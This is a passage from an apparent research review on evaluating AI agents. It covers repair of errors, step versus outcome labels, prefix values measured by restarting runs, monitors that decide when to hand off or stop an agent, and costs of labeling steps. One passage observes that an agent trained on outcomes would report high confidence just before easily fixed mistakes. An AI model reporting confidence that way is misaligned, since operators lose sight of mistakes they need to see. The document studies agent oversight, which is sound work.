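Task completion did not fall steadily with distance from the error. GPT 5.5 completed about as many tasks 15 steps after the root cause as immediately after it. Between 20 and 25 steps, completion fell for every agent that had completed any tasks at 20, and Hu and colleagues point out that the screenshot of the original mistake drops out of the agent's 20-screenshot history at that distance. But the set of tasks also changes, since only 231 of the 602 starting states have a version 25 steps later.

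An agent also needs enough steps left to repair a mistake. The WebArena agents had at most 30 steps, so a 78-step repair could not have occurred there, and a run ended early after three invalid actions in a row. ALFWorld agents often got back to where they had been before their first mistake, but seldom had enough of their 50 steps left to finish the task.

### Does repairing a mistake lead to success?

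In *When to Intervene?*, 727 runs contained at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0 percent of the runs where they repaired every error, 18.0 percent where they repaired some, and 20.6 percent where they repaired none. Duan and colleagues conclude that self-repair can support task completion. But the comparison pools tasks of different difficulty, and easier tasks make both repair and success more likely.

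Differences in task difficulty alone could produce almost the same figures. Suppose agents make one mistake in each of 200 runs, half on easy tasks and half on hard ones, and repair 80 of the mistakes on easy tasks and 20 on hard ones. Suppose also that 70 percent of the easy runs and 10 percent of the hard ones succeed, whether or not the mistake is repaired. Then 58 of the 100 runs with a repair succeed (56 easy and two hard), compared with 22 of the 100 runs without one (14 easy and eight hard).

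Repairs certainly make some difference, since an agent that types in the address bar by mistake can't book a flight until it corrects the error. But other factors also widen the gap between the figures. A run with one mistake is much more likely to have every mistake repaired than a run with five. If each repair had an even chance, the probabilities would be 50 and 3 percent, and the run with five mistakes is probably on a harder task. A stronger model may also be better at both repairing mistakes and completing tasks. And sometimes the unrepaired error is itself the failure, as when the final reservation has the wrong date.

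Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 coding runs, in which the familiar link between longer runs and failure reversed once the researchers controlled for task difficulty.

Duan and colleagues also found that after repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type in that run, but 47.5 percent of later errors of a different type. They suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first repair. Another possible explanation is that some types of error are easy to repair, so an agent that repaired one would probably repair the next without having learned anything.

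Shahnovsky and Dror note that their two web agents' recovery rates, 36 and 31 percent, are close to their overall success rates, 38.4 and 36.3 percent, which suggests to them that recovery and completion are related. Two agents are too few to show that. The success rates are also doubtful, because they also report rates between 2.5 and 13 percent for each of the five kinds of website, and an overall rate can't be higher than all the rates it averages.

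About a fifth of the runs with no repaired errors succeeded anyway, so some of the errors the annotators marked did no lasting harm. And 40 percent of the runs with every error repaired still failed. To measure how much a particular mistake lowered the chance of success, an evaluator would have to restart the agent from just before and just after the mistake and compare how often it succeeds.

### What a repair does to each score

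The completion rates from *When to Intervene?* give a rough idea of how much a repair changes the score a confidence receives. The table assumes one wrong action per run and shows the mean squared error on those actions for an agent that gave them a confidence of 0.2 and for one that gave them 0.9.

| Confidence in the wrong action | Step label | Inherited label, mistake repaired (60.0% succeed) | Inherited label, mistake not repaired (20.6% succeed) |
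|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

The agent that doubted its mistakes scores far better against the step labels. It scores slightly worse against labels inherited from the final outcome when the mistakes were repaired, because most of those runs succeeded. An agent trained on the outcome would learn to report high confidence just before a mistake it can easily fix. An operator who reads that number as confidence in the action would miss the mistakes they might want to see.

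Step labels have the opposite fault, because they penalize minor mistakes as heavily as serious ones. A confidence of 0.9 in a wrong step gets a squared error of 0.81 whether the agent opened the wrong menu or emailed the wrong person. An agent that explores by trial and error can collect many such penalties even if it completes the task without doing any harm. Under the strict distance rule, a step that undoes a mistake also counts as correct because it shortens the remaining plan, so an agent that keeps making and undoing the same mistake has half its steps marked correct without making progress.

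Outcome labels don't reflect how much money or how many steps a repair takes. Suppose the booking agent buys a ticket for the wrong day, cancels it for an $80 fee and buys the right one. The final check finds the right reservation and labels the run 1, the same as if the agent had bought the right ticket the first time. If the agent's confidence in the wrong purchase was 0.9, its squared error against that label is 0.01. A two-step repair and a 78-step repair also get the same label if both runs succeed.

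An evaluator can record fees, extra steps and irreversible actions separately to recover some of the information an outcome score leaves out. Otherwise an operator who compares agents by outcome score may pick the one that spends the most money fixing its own mistakes.

When an agent makes a mistake, the operator's decision to step in depends on a third event, whether the agent will repair it. The desktop agents repaired more than half of their errors without help, so stopping them at every error would often have been unnecessary. Duan and colleagues therefore recommend saving help for errors that the agent probably won't fix. They trained a predictor on the five steps before an error and a language model's opinion. On 238 test errors from the three desktop agents, it was right 74 to 77 percent of the time. The published rates imply that always predicting a repair would have been right 56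 to 67 percent of the time. The predictor still missed between a quarter and two fifths of the errors that went unrepaired. It was also given the step where the error occurred, and the study didn't test whether stepping in at the flagged errors led to more finished tasks.

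## Do marked mistakes show where the chance of success fell?

An annotator marks a step as a mistake after reading the record of the run, and that judgment doesn't show how much the step lowered the chance of success. An agent may recover from a bad step, or fail because of one that looks harmless. To measure the drop, one can restart the agent many times from just before and just after the step and compare the success rates.

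### The chance of success at each point

Write V(hₜ) for the prefix value, the agent's chance of success if it continues from hₜ, the history of the run up to and including step t, with the steps it has left. Before the first step it equals the agent's success rate on the task. After the last step it equals the outcome, 0 or 1. The fall at step t is

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

Suppose the booking agent paid a nonrefundable fare without adding the bag, and an evaluator restarts it ten times from each point of that failed run.

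| Point in the run | Successes in ten restarts | Fall at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 7 | – |
| After the account lookup | 7 | 0 |
| After the flight search | 8 | −0.1 |
| After reading the fare rules | 8 | 0 |
| After the payment | 0 | 0.8 |

The falls add up to 0.7, the agent's starting chance of success. They add up to the starting chance in every failed run, because the values in between cancel out. Each step therefore gets a share of the loss, and a negative fall means the step improved the agent's chances.

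Ten restarts give only a rough estimate. If the true chance is 0.8, the share of successes has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or 0.13, so the rise from seven to eight successes is within sampling error. Even if the payment had lowered the count from eight to five, the drop of 0.3 would have been only 1.5 times its standard error of 0.20. An agent with a 25 percent chance of success fails ten times in a row about 6 percent of the time.

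Each step has a prefix value, just as it has a step label, but the evaluator measures the prefix value entirely from outcomes. A task forecast that uses everything in the run so far should equal the prefix value at that step. An evaluator who knows the prefix value can compare a forecast of 0.9 with a measured 0.3, instead of with a single outcome of 0 or 1.

However, the chance of success depends on the agent. If the booking agent forgets the bag every time, its chance of success is 0 from the start, so paying doesn't lower it, although any clerk would mark the payment as a mistake. A fall in that chance shows that a step was worse than what this agent usually does from that point.

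### Restarting failed coding runs

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured prefix values on real software bugs and compared them with the mistakes that judge models marked. Their main agent, built on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, attempted 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times each, with up to 100 steps per attempt. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. The researchers took failed runs only from the 21 tasks it solved two to six times, because an agent that never solves a task has no chance of success to lose.

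To restart a run from the middle, the researchers reran its recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and compared every output with the record. They dropped about a quarter of the runs because the outputs didn't match, for instance when a command printed random values. This left 47 failed runs. From each restored state, the agent received its recorded history, with nothing added, and continued with the steps it had left. The benchmark's tests determined whether it succeeded.

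They began with eight restarts at every fifth step, or every tenth step late in a run. They then searched between those points for the largest falls in the chance of success, and used up to 32 restarts on each side of a fall to confirm it. They also ran at least 16 restarts on each side of the steps the judges had marked. The 47 runs took 15,576 restarts. A weaker agent built on Qwen3.5-9B added 60 failed runs and 20,720 restarts.

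Shen and colleagues define the point of no return as the earliest step from which the prefix value stays at or below 0.15, with 95 percent confidence. With 24 restarts, this requires that none succeed. Annotators in the command-line study from the previous section placed this point by reading the run, whereas Shen and colleagues use restarts. Success may still be possible after this point. In two of the 47 runs, the rule places it before the first step, although the agent had solved each task in two of its eight original attempts.

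### What the judges marked

Four OpenAI models served as judges: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3. Each read the 47 failed runs and ten successful ones, without knowing which were which, and for each run named the earliest error or answered that there was none. The instructions defined an error as a thought or action that was wrong given the evidence at that point and that contributed to a wrong outcome.

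The judges often disagreed. GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer on 21 of the 57 runs, the highest agreement between judges from different model generations. On the 47 failed runs, they gave the same answer 14 times, and six of those shared answers were that the run contained no mistake. The two GPT-6 judges gave the same answer on 52 of the 57 runs, so having both adds little to having one.

The next table compares the marks on the failed runs with the measured prefix values. The "largest fall" is the step, or short stretch of steps, where the prefix value dropped the most.

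| Judge | Steps marked | Before the largest fall | At it | After it | After the point of no return | No fall at the marked step | Successful runs marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 | 23 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46 | 24 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 21 | 4 of 10 |
| o3 | 34 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 17 | 26 | 3 of 10 |
| All four | 162 | 67 | 7 | 45 | 43 | 107 | |

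For 107 of the 162 marked mistakes (66 percent), the agent succeeded at least as often when it continued from just after the marked step as from just before it. For the weaker agent, the share was 63 percent. Only seven marks fell on the step where the run's chance of success dropped the most.

The 66 percent doesn't prove that each of those steps was harmless. With 16 restarts on each side, a true fall from 0.4 to 0.3 would show up as no fall about a third of the time. Also, 43 of the marks came after the point of no return, when the chance of success was already too low to fall much. Only nine of the 162 marks showed a fall of 0.2 or more, which is firmer evidence because 16 restarts would usually reveal a fall that large.

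The count of seven also comes from a harsh test, because many runs have no single decisive step. In 17 of the 47 runs, at least half of the total loss in the chance of success came at one point. In the other 30, the loss was spread over several steps. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure on the measured curves, it found the exact step with the largest fall only 28 percent of the time. They conclude that benchmarks shouldn't grade judges on naming one exact step.

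The judges differed sharply in how often they marked mistakes in successful runs. The GPT-6 judges marked a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs, and in all ten of the weaker agent's. GPT-5.5 and o3 marked mistakes in only three or four, but they also found no mistake in about a quarter of the failed runs. A successful run can contain a real error that the agent repaired, but the instructions count only errors that contribute to a wrong outcome, so no error in these runs qualifies.

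Human labels might have done better, but the study can't settle this. One person with a software background labeled 30 of the failed runs and the ten successful ones, and marked a mistake in only one of the successful runs. The researchers could check ten of the marks with restarts, and they found no fall in the chance of success at five of them.

### A harmless search that lost the task

One run shows that a judge can mark a mistake well after restarts stop succeeding. The agent was fixing a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. At step 5 it read the code that contained the bug, and 9 of 32 restarts from there succeeded. At step 6 it decided that different code must handle the spacing and searched for that file. None of the 32 restarts from there succeeded. Three judges marked step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and o3 marked step 49, a test run that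 passed.

An annotator would probably label the search at step 6 as correct or harmless, since looking at another file breaks nothing. High confidence in that action would then score well against the step label. But a good forecast of the task outcome should have dropped from about 0.28 to nearly 0 at the same step.

The search is typical of the failed runs. In 35 of the 47, the largest fall in the chance of success came at or before the agent's first change to the code. About 81 percent of the steps with the largest fall only read something, but so did 75 percent of all steps, so the type of action does little to predict a large fall. The judges chose edits 31 percent of the time, although edits made up only 6 percent of the steps with the largest fall. They tended to mark the step where a wrong idea reached the code rather than the earlier step where the agent adopted it.

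The chance of success can also fall gradually. On a bug in the mathematics library SymPy, six of eight restarts from step 5 succeeded, but the chance then shrank over about twenty steps as the agent pursued a wrong explanation. The GPT-6 judges marked step 7, where that explanation first appeared. The other two judges marked step 34, where the agent applied its fix, six steps after the point of no return.

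### Would the marks help an operator restart the agent?

Shen and colleagues calculated how often the agent would succeed if an operator abandoned a run at a chosen step and started over with only the number of steps left. Without restarts, the agent would succeed in 44 percent of attempts at the affected tasks. Restarting at the first step where a fresh start had a chance of success at least 0.10 higher than continuing would raise this to 57 percent. Restarting wherever a judge had marked a mistake would lower the success rate by three to eight percentage points, partly because it would also stop runs that went on to succeed.

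The 57 percent figure depends on the operator never restarting a run that would have succeeded, and on values that took hundreds of restarts to measure. The researchers checked part of the calculation with 240 real fresh starts on 30 of the runs. The agent succeeded in 39 percent of these starts, compared with the predicted 45 percent and an estimated 26 percent for continuing. But in 13 of the 30 runs the chosen restart point was before the first step, where restarting is the same as continuing, so any predicted gain there is sampling error.

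The step limit also affects the measurements. The main agent ran out of steps in 31 percent of its restarts, and the weaker agent did in 58 percent. When the researchers gave ten of the main agent's runs the full 100 steps at every restart, the largest fall in the chance of success came later in four of them. Some falls therefore happened because the agent was running out of steps, not because it made a wrong decision.

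Both agents use models from the same family, run in the same program and fix bugs in Python projects. A stronger agent restarted from the same states might recover from the wrong diagnosis in the Matplotlib run, in which case the point of no return would move or disappear. Prefix values for one agent can't serve as labels for another without a new set of restarts.

### Why equal risk can call for different responses

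A low prefix value tells an operator that the agent will probably fail, but not whether stepping in would help. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the intervention advantage of an action i, such as handing the task to a stronger model, as

Aᵢ(hₜ) = E[U | do i at hₜ] − E[U | continue from hₜ]

where U is the utility of how the run ends, minus the costs along the way. Lin and colleagues adopt the same definition. The prefix value helps to determine the second term. It contains no information about the first.

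Suppose a success is worth 1, a failure −1, and giving up 0, and handing off to a human clerk subtracts 0.05 from the score. The booking agent has a 0.2 chance of success at each of two points. At one, it can't work out the fare page, which a clerk would get right nine times in ten. At the other, the flight is full and the booking depends on a cancellation, which is equally likely whether the agent or a clerk is waiting.

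| | Confusing fare page | Full flight |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if the agent continues | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Utility of continuing | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Chance of success after a handoff | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Utility of a handoff | +0.75 | −0.65 |
| Intervention advantage of a handoff | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Utility of giving up | 0 | 0 |
| Best response | Hand off | Give up |

A perfectly calibrated forecast is 0.2 at both points, so a rule that uses only the forecast has to treat them alike.

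Zhang and colleagues tested how often this matters in ALFWorld. They returned two small agents to the same point in a run to compare letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best at 46 percent of the points and quitting at 48 percent. The two kinds of point were mixed along the risk scale.

Recalibrating the agent's confidence cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret, the utility lost by not choosing the best response in hindsight, at 0.318. This kind of recalibration changes the confidence scores but keeps their order, so an operator who is free to move the threshold gets the same set of decisions as before.

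Changing what the monitor learned to predict had a much larger effect. With the same inputs, model type and decision procedure, regret was 0.513 for a monitor trained to predict failure and 0.094 for one trained to predict the utility of a handoff.

In a live test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took over when the monitor triggered a handoff. The monitor trained on failures handed off 48 percent of the tasks, and 37 percent succeeded. The one trained on the results of interventions handed off 35 percent, and 45 percent succeeded. The two monitors also differed in their inputs and decision rules, so the live test doesn't isolate the effect of the training target as the offline test did.

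The size of the benefit depends on the help available. Zhang and colleagues used a near-perfect expert in the offline ALFWorld tests. In the tests where the same model checked its own answer, regret fell by only 0.029 on GSM8K and 0.019 on HotpotQA, and the HotpotQA drop could be due to chance.

### Does uncertainty show where to step in?

In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured how stepping in at different points affected the final scores of 1,864 agent runs. The runs used Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B on ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated phone apps. At every step except the last, the researchers inserted one message and let the agent finish from there. They tested four kinds of message separately: the agent's own reflection on its progress, a critic's correction, a next action written by a stronger model, and advice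 based on past failures. They then compared the final scores of the resulting 82,000 or so continuations with those of the original runs.

They also computed 14 uncertainty measures at every step from the model's token probabilities. On AppWorld, a classifier that used all 14 measures from a finished run identified failures with an AUROC of 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. So uncertainty does help show which runs failed.

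Uncertainty barely showed where help would work. Within each failed run, Li and colleagues ranked the steps by uncertainty and by how much past-failure advice at that step improved the final score. The two rankings agreed best when uncertainty was measured by P(True), the model's own probability that its step was right, but even then the median rank correlation was 0.15. For every measure, the correlation was negative in at least a quarter of the runs. Still, the step that P(True) ranked first was the best place to intervene more often than a random step was.

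The measures that best detected failing runs were not the best at locating helpful steps. Across the 14 measures, rankings on the two tasks had a correlation of −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen. P(True) was the most useful measure for choosing a step, but it was one of the worst detectors of failure for Gemma and did worse than chance for Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.44. An operator who chose a measure by its AUROC against the outcome would have passed it over.

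Part of the weak correlation may be noise in the measured effects. Each effect comes from a single continuation, while Shen and colleagues needed 16 or more restarts to measure one point. Rewinding the agent and letting it run again, with no message, also changed results. On ALFWorld, a monitor that learned only where to rewind improved Gemma's results by 4.6 points and Qwen's by 9.4.

Step labels were no better as a guide. Li and colleagues report that intervening at a step judged incorrect helped less than intervening at one judged correct. In the failed runs that an intervention could rescue, the first judged error usually came in the last third of the run, but intervening helped most in the middle. This fits the Matplotlib run, where the judges marked the error long after the agent had lost its chance of success.

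Interrupting an agent can also do harm. A message at a random step of a successful AppWorld run lowered its score by an average of up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, depending on the kind of message. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports a similar result for a Qwen agent on HotpotQA. The agent answered 57.0 percent of questions correctly when left alone, 48.3 percent when interrupted at a random fifth of its steps, and 54.0 percent with the best setting of a trained critic.

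Li and colleagues then trained a monitor on all 14 measures to predict the effect of stepping in, and limited how many successful runs it could disturb. Agents did better with the monitor than without it in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and timing, by 7.8 points on average. To test the choice of target, they trained the same monitor on other labels. The table gives the percentage of AppWorld tasks that Gemma completed, first when the monitor chose a step after seeing the whole run, then when it had to decide during the run.

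| What the monitor learned to predict | After the run | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| Whether the run failed | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Whether the step was correct | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| Prefix value | 71.4 | 72.1 |
| Measured effect of stepping in | 73.4 | 73.6 |

Training on the measured effect gave the best results in both columns. When the monitor could choose any step of a finished run, training on the run's outcome gained almost nothing, and training on step correctness or prefix value gained about half as much as training on the measured effect. During the run, the results for the four targets were within 1.5 points of each other, less than the 1.8-point standard deviation of the best monitor's results across task splits.

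## What do step labels cost, and what can replace them?

Scoring an agent's confidence in each action requires a label for every step. Suppose an evaluator collects 500 trajectories of 40 steps and asks two people to judge each step. That makes 500 × 40 × 2 = 40,000 judgments. Scoring the same trajectories against the task outcome takes 500 checks, which a program can often do.

Zhao and colleagues annotated command-line runs containing more than 63,000 steps, about 35 per run. They considered purely manual annotation too expensive, so two people independently reviewed each failed run using labels drafted by Claude Opus 4.6. Cohen's kappa between the two reviewers was 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label, but starting from the same draft may have raised their agreement.

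### Hours and pay

The time people need per run depends on what they have to mark. In *Counsel* (2026), people took about 20 minutes to review the errors that judge models had already flagged in a customer-service run, and 30 minutes for a run on a coding benchmark. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates the annotation time for two older datasets. Annotators of Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, spent 84.3 hours naming the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Annotators of TRAIL, which locates errors in 148 runs, spent about 115 minutes per run.

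The table applies these times to 500 runs, at the $20 an hour that Ma and colleagues assume.

| Dataset | What people marked | Minutes per run | Hours for 500 runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | One agent and one step | 27, all annotators together | 229 | $4,600 |
| Counsel | Errors flagged by a model | 20 to 30, one annotator | 167 to 250 | $3,300 to $5,000 |
| TRAIL | Errors throughout the run | 115, all annotators together | 958 | $19,200 |

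None of these tasks required two people to label every step, so 40,000 judgments would probably cost more than the estimates in the first two rows. Reviewers who can follow a database migration may also charge more than $20 an hour.

Outcome labels also take a lot of work when no program can check the result. For *OSReward* (2026), three people judged whether each agent run had completed its task on a computer, reading every screenshot, thought and action before giving a verdict. Two senior reviewers decided the runs on which the three disagreed. The work, including a further check of the hardest cases, took roughly 800 hours. If annotators have to read the whole run to judge its outcome, labeling its steps as well adds less work than the comparison of 40,000 judgments with 500 suggests.

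### Why a step is harder to judge than a result

To judge a step, an annotator has to know what the agent knew at that point and what its earlier actions had changed. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning run in which an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as two-night totals. Later checks corrected a separate mistake in the food and activity budget but left the hotel total unchanged. An annotator who started reading at those checks would have seen the agents checking their budget carefully and might have missed the hotel error.

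The runs in that benchmark average 156 steps, and half of them continue for at least 48 steps after the error that caused the failure. The annotators, 22 graduate students in computer science, had to name the earliest decisive error that the agents never repaired. When two of them marked the same run, they chose the same step 40.3 percent of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1 percent of the time. Two experts settled the disagreements, and the researchers discarded 60 of the 1,200 runs they reviewed, partly because some remained ambiguous.

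The 89.1 percent agreement among AgentProcessBench's annotators looks much better, but they labeled every step. If two people label the same 150 steps and each marks one step as wrong, but not the same one, they agree on 148 labels (98.7 percent) and disagree completely about where the run went wrong.

Annotators also have to decide what counts as a step. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a coordinating agent sent questions to worker agents. One worker gave two wrong answers, each after four rounds of searching. That makes two wrong steps if a step is a reply, and eight if a step is a round of searching. Another worker, asked to confirm that Bill McCutcheon was an actor, wrongly reasoned that he was a software engineer but then correctly answered yes. An evaluator who pools confidences over all steps would therefore score the same run differently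 depending on how finely the log divides it.

### Annotrace

The program Annotrace presents this choice to the annotator. It reads six common log formats and converts each run into a nested list, in which a delegated question contains the worker's reply, and the reply contains the worker's rounds of searching. Annotrace doesn't select a step for labeling if it contains finer steps, so no one labels the same work twice.

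In Annotrace, the user writes the questions, such as "Was this step correct?", and can make one question depend on the answer to another. A language model can read ten randomly chosen runs and propose up to three questions with up to four labels each. It can then answer the same questions the person will answer. Annotrace records whether a person or a model gave each answer, and a model's suggestion never replaces a human decision.

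Huang and colleagues found that two models gave the same answer to 20 of 22 questions on six runs (91 percent, with a kappa of 0.82), though the true agreement rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 71 and 99 percent. Annotrace also divided 40 runs into the same 235 units as an earlier manual effort, which confirms the division into steps but not the labels. The researchers did not report how often people and models agreed, or how long human annotators took. A model takes three to five seconds per run, so it would finish 500 runs in under 45 minutes, but the study doesn't show how many of its labels a person would accept.

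### Restarting from every step

PRM800K, published in 2023, contains human labels for about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to math problems, about 94 times as many step labels as AgentProcessBench. Labeling at this scale was probably easier for math because the whole state of a written solution is on the page, so an annotator doesn't have to reconstruct the state of a website or a file system.

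*Math-Shepherd*, from the same year, labels steps without human annotators. A model continues a solution several times from each step, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. This requires knowing the correct answer to each problem.

With agents, each continuation has to act in a restored environment. If an evaluator restarts a 40-step run eight times after every step and lets each continuation run to step 40, the restarts take 6,240 steps, 156 times as many as the original run. For 500 runs, that comes to about 3.1 million steps. Shen and colleagues restarted their coding agent only at selected points and still averaged 331 restarts per run.

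Restarts also estimate the prefix value, so their labels suit a forecast of the task outcome better than confidence in a single action. AgenTracer, a 2025 method, replays failed runs with changes or inserts faults into runs, then trains a small model on the results to locate errors.

### Tasks with known answers

Ma and colleagues avoid annotation in MAADBench by building tasks out of small problems whose answers they already know. A team of agents plays an escape room in which each action is one such problem, such as a calculation, a line of code to evaluate or a tool call. Several actions make a puzzle, and several puzzles make a room. A program checks every action, so runs with newer models need no annotators. The researchers released 5,200 labeled runs.

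The labels show that agents did better on individual steps than on whole tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 got 89.1 percent of its actions right but completed 48.0 percent of the rooms, and GPT-5.4 got 82.2 percent right but completed 24.4 percent. Depending on the model, 7.7 to 30.4 percent of the failures occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved.

The method works because the designers fix the sequence of actions in advance. An agent that books travel or repairs software chooses its own route, and if the designers didn't foresee that route, nobody has correct answers to score its steps against. Calibration measured in the escape room may not carry over to these tasks.

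### A model that reads the finished run

For ordinary tasks, the cheapest substitute for human step labels is a language model that labels each step after the run ends. The hindsight votes in the Critic Experience Bank were labels of this kind, and they were good enough to improve a critic's calibration. How useful such labels are for testing calibration depends on how closely they match human labels.

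In AgentProcessBench, the best judge matched 81.6 percent of the human labels, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with extended reasoning matched 68.5 percent. A judge that called every step correct would match about 63 percent, based on the published shares of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that even strong judges label too many steps correct. The judges had the most trouble with neutral steps, such as a sensible search that finds nothing, and often labeled them correct.

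Training on human labels can improve a judge. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of their labeled runs, and its agreement with the human labels on the other 200 rose from 55.3 to 74.6 percent. The dataset contains five runs of each task, so if runs of the same task appeared in both the training and test sets, some of the gain may come from familiarity with the tasks.

Imperfect step labels can still help choose between attempts at a task. Fan and colleagues had an agent attempt each GAIA task eight times and used a judge to pick one attempt. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the judge, picking an attempt by its predicted outcome gave the correct answer on 56.6 percent of tasks. Using the step labels to choose among the attempts that the judge expected to succeed raised this to 64.2 percent. Picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have given 77.4 percent.

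### Finding the step that lost the run

Another group of methods looks only for the decisive error in a failed run, and researchers usually test them on Who&When. The benchmark has 126 runs by automatically assembled teams of agents, none longer than ten steps, and 58 runs by a hand-built team, which average 52 steps. A method scores a point only if it names the exact step the human annotators chose.

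*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has a language model search for the error in stages. The model first uses the question, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final answer to work out how the task should go. It doesn't see the intermediate steps yet, because a run built on one early mistake can look internally consistent. It then summarizes the run at different levels of detail and picks suspicious steps.

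Next it labels how those steps relate, such as whether a later step builds on an earlier one, repeats it, corrects it or introduces a new error. Mistakes that the agents corrected, or whose results they never used, are no longer candidates. For the three strongest remaining candidates, the model judges whether fixing that step would have produced the right answer. Finally it compares its choice with the two steps on either side. The method doesn't restart the agents to test the fix, so its conclusion depends on the model's prediction of what would have happened.

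Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, propose a method called SOAP that learns from failed runs without labels on their steps. An open-weight model reads each step, and its internal activations give a vector for the step. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so the collected vectors mainly describe ordinary behavior. SOAP finds the directions along which the vectors vary and keeps a selected band of them. If v is a step's vector and u₁ to u_K are the K directions in the band, the step's error score is

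S(v) = 1 / (mean of (v · u_k)² over k + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Steps that fit the ordinary pattern poorly get high scores.

A later step can look worse than the mistake that caused it, as when an agent clicks the wrong link and then struggles on an irrelevant page. SOAP uses the model's attention weights to estimate how much each later step relied on each earlier one, and adds part of the later steps' scores to the steps they relied on. This raised accuracy from 39.2 to 47.6 percent on the short runs but made almost no difference on the long runs (33.3 versus 34.5 percent).

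The table shows how often several methods named the exact step.

| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one prompt with the whole run | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one prompt with the whole run | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| FALAT with MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% |
| FALAT with DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0% | 29.1% |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |

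The best methods therefore miss the step in more than half of the short runs and about two thirds of the long ones. On the short runs, random guessing would be right at least 10 percent of the time. The difference between SOAP and FALAT is uncertain because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on half of each set, so SOAP's result on the long runs is ten correct answers out of 29. They also used human step labels from another fifth of the runs to choose SOAP's settings, so the method needs fewer step labels but still needs some.

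Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also tried using perplexity as the error score. A step has high perplexity when the model assigns low probability to its text. This score found the decisive step in 3.7 percent of the short runs, which is worse than guessing, so an evaluator can't use low token probability as a sign of a mistake.

The exact step is even harder to identify in longer runs. In LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues tested five existing methods with the same language model. The methods identified the exact step in 30.4 to 36.4 percent of Who&When runs, but in only 2.8 to 13.2 percent of LongRCA Bench runs, where FALAT scored lowest. The researchers' own method reached 24.1 percent on LongRCA Bench. The benchmarks also differ in task types, so length may not be the only reason for the gap.

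The approximate location of a mistake may be enough for a developer deciding where to start reading. With MiniMax 2.5, FALAT picked a step within five steps of the human choice in 53.4 percent of the long Who&When runs. Labeling errors matter more when the labels are used to score confidence. Suppose every failed run has ten steps and exactly one mistake, and an agent gives that mistake a confidence of 0 and every other step 1. Its AUROC against the true labels is 1. If a method finds the mistake 47.6 percent of the time and otherwise marks one of the correct steps, about 90 percent of its labels are right, but the agent's AUROC against them is 0.71.

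These methods also mark only one step in each failed run, so they miss any other mistakes in that run and every mistake in runs that succeeded.

### Agreement with correct solutions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, score every step by how well it matches solutions that reached the right answer. They work on math problems and on questions that combine several facts, not on agents. A model solves each problem 20 times, and an answer key separates the correct solutions from the wrong ones. In the simpler version, the confidence in a step is

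c = average, over the correct solutions, of the step's similarity to the steps in that solution

where the similarity to a solution is either its best match or its average match. In the other version, called GIBS, a graph records which results each step depends on, and a small trained network predicts which steps belong to the structure that correct solutions share.

GIBS had the best AUROC in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, with values between 0.58 and 0.81. In a manual check of 100 wrong solutions, 50 from each of two models, the step with the lowest confidence matched the error a person identified in 30 cases for one model and 40 for the other. Of the 20 percent of steps with the lowest confidence, 15 to 22 percent were correct.

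The method needs correct solutions to compare with. When Liu and colleagues replaced the answer key with the model's most common answer, the AUROC barely changed for Phi-4 (0.661 against 0.662), because about 80 percent of the solutions they selected this way were correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, only about 28 percent were correct, and the AUROC fell from 0.647 to 0.573.

An agent's actions are harder to compare than lines of algebra. The same search can return different results on different days, and attempting a nonrefundable booking 20 times would mean paying 20 fares. A valid but rare sequence of actions would get a low score, as it does when an evaluator compares actions with a single human demonstration. The method can't score anything on a task the agent never completes.

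### Correctness or agreement with the labeler?

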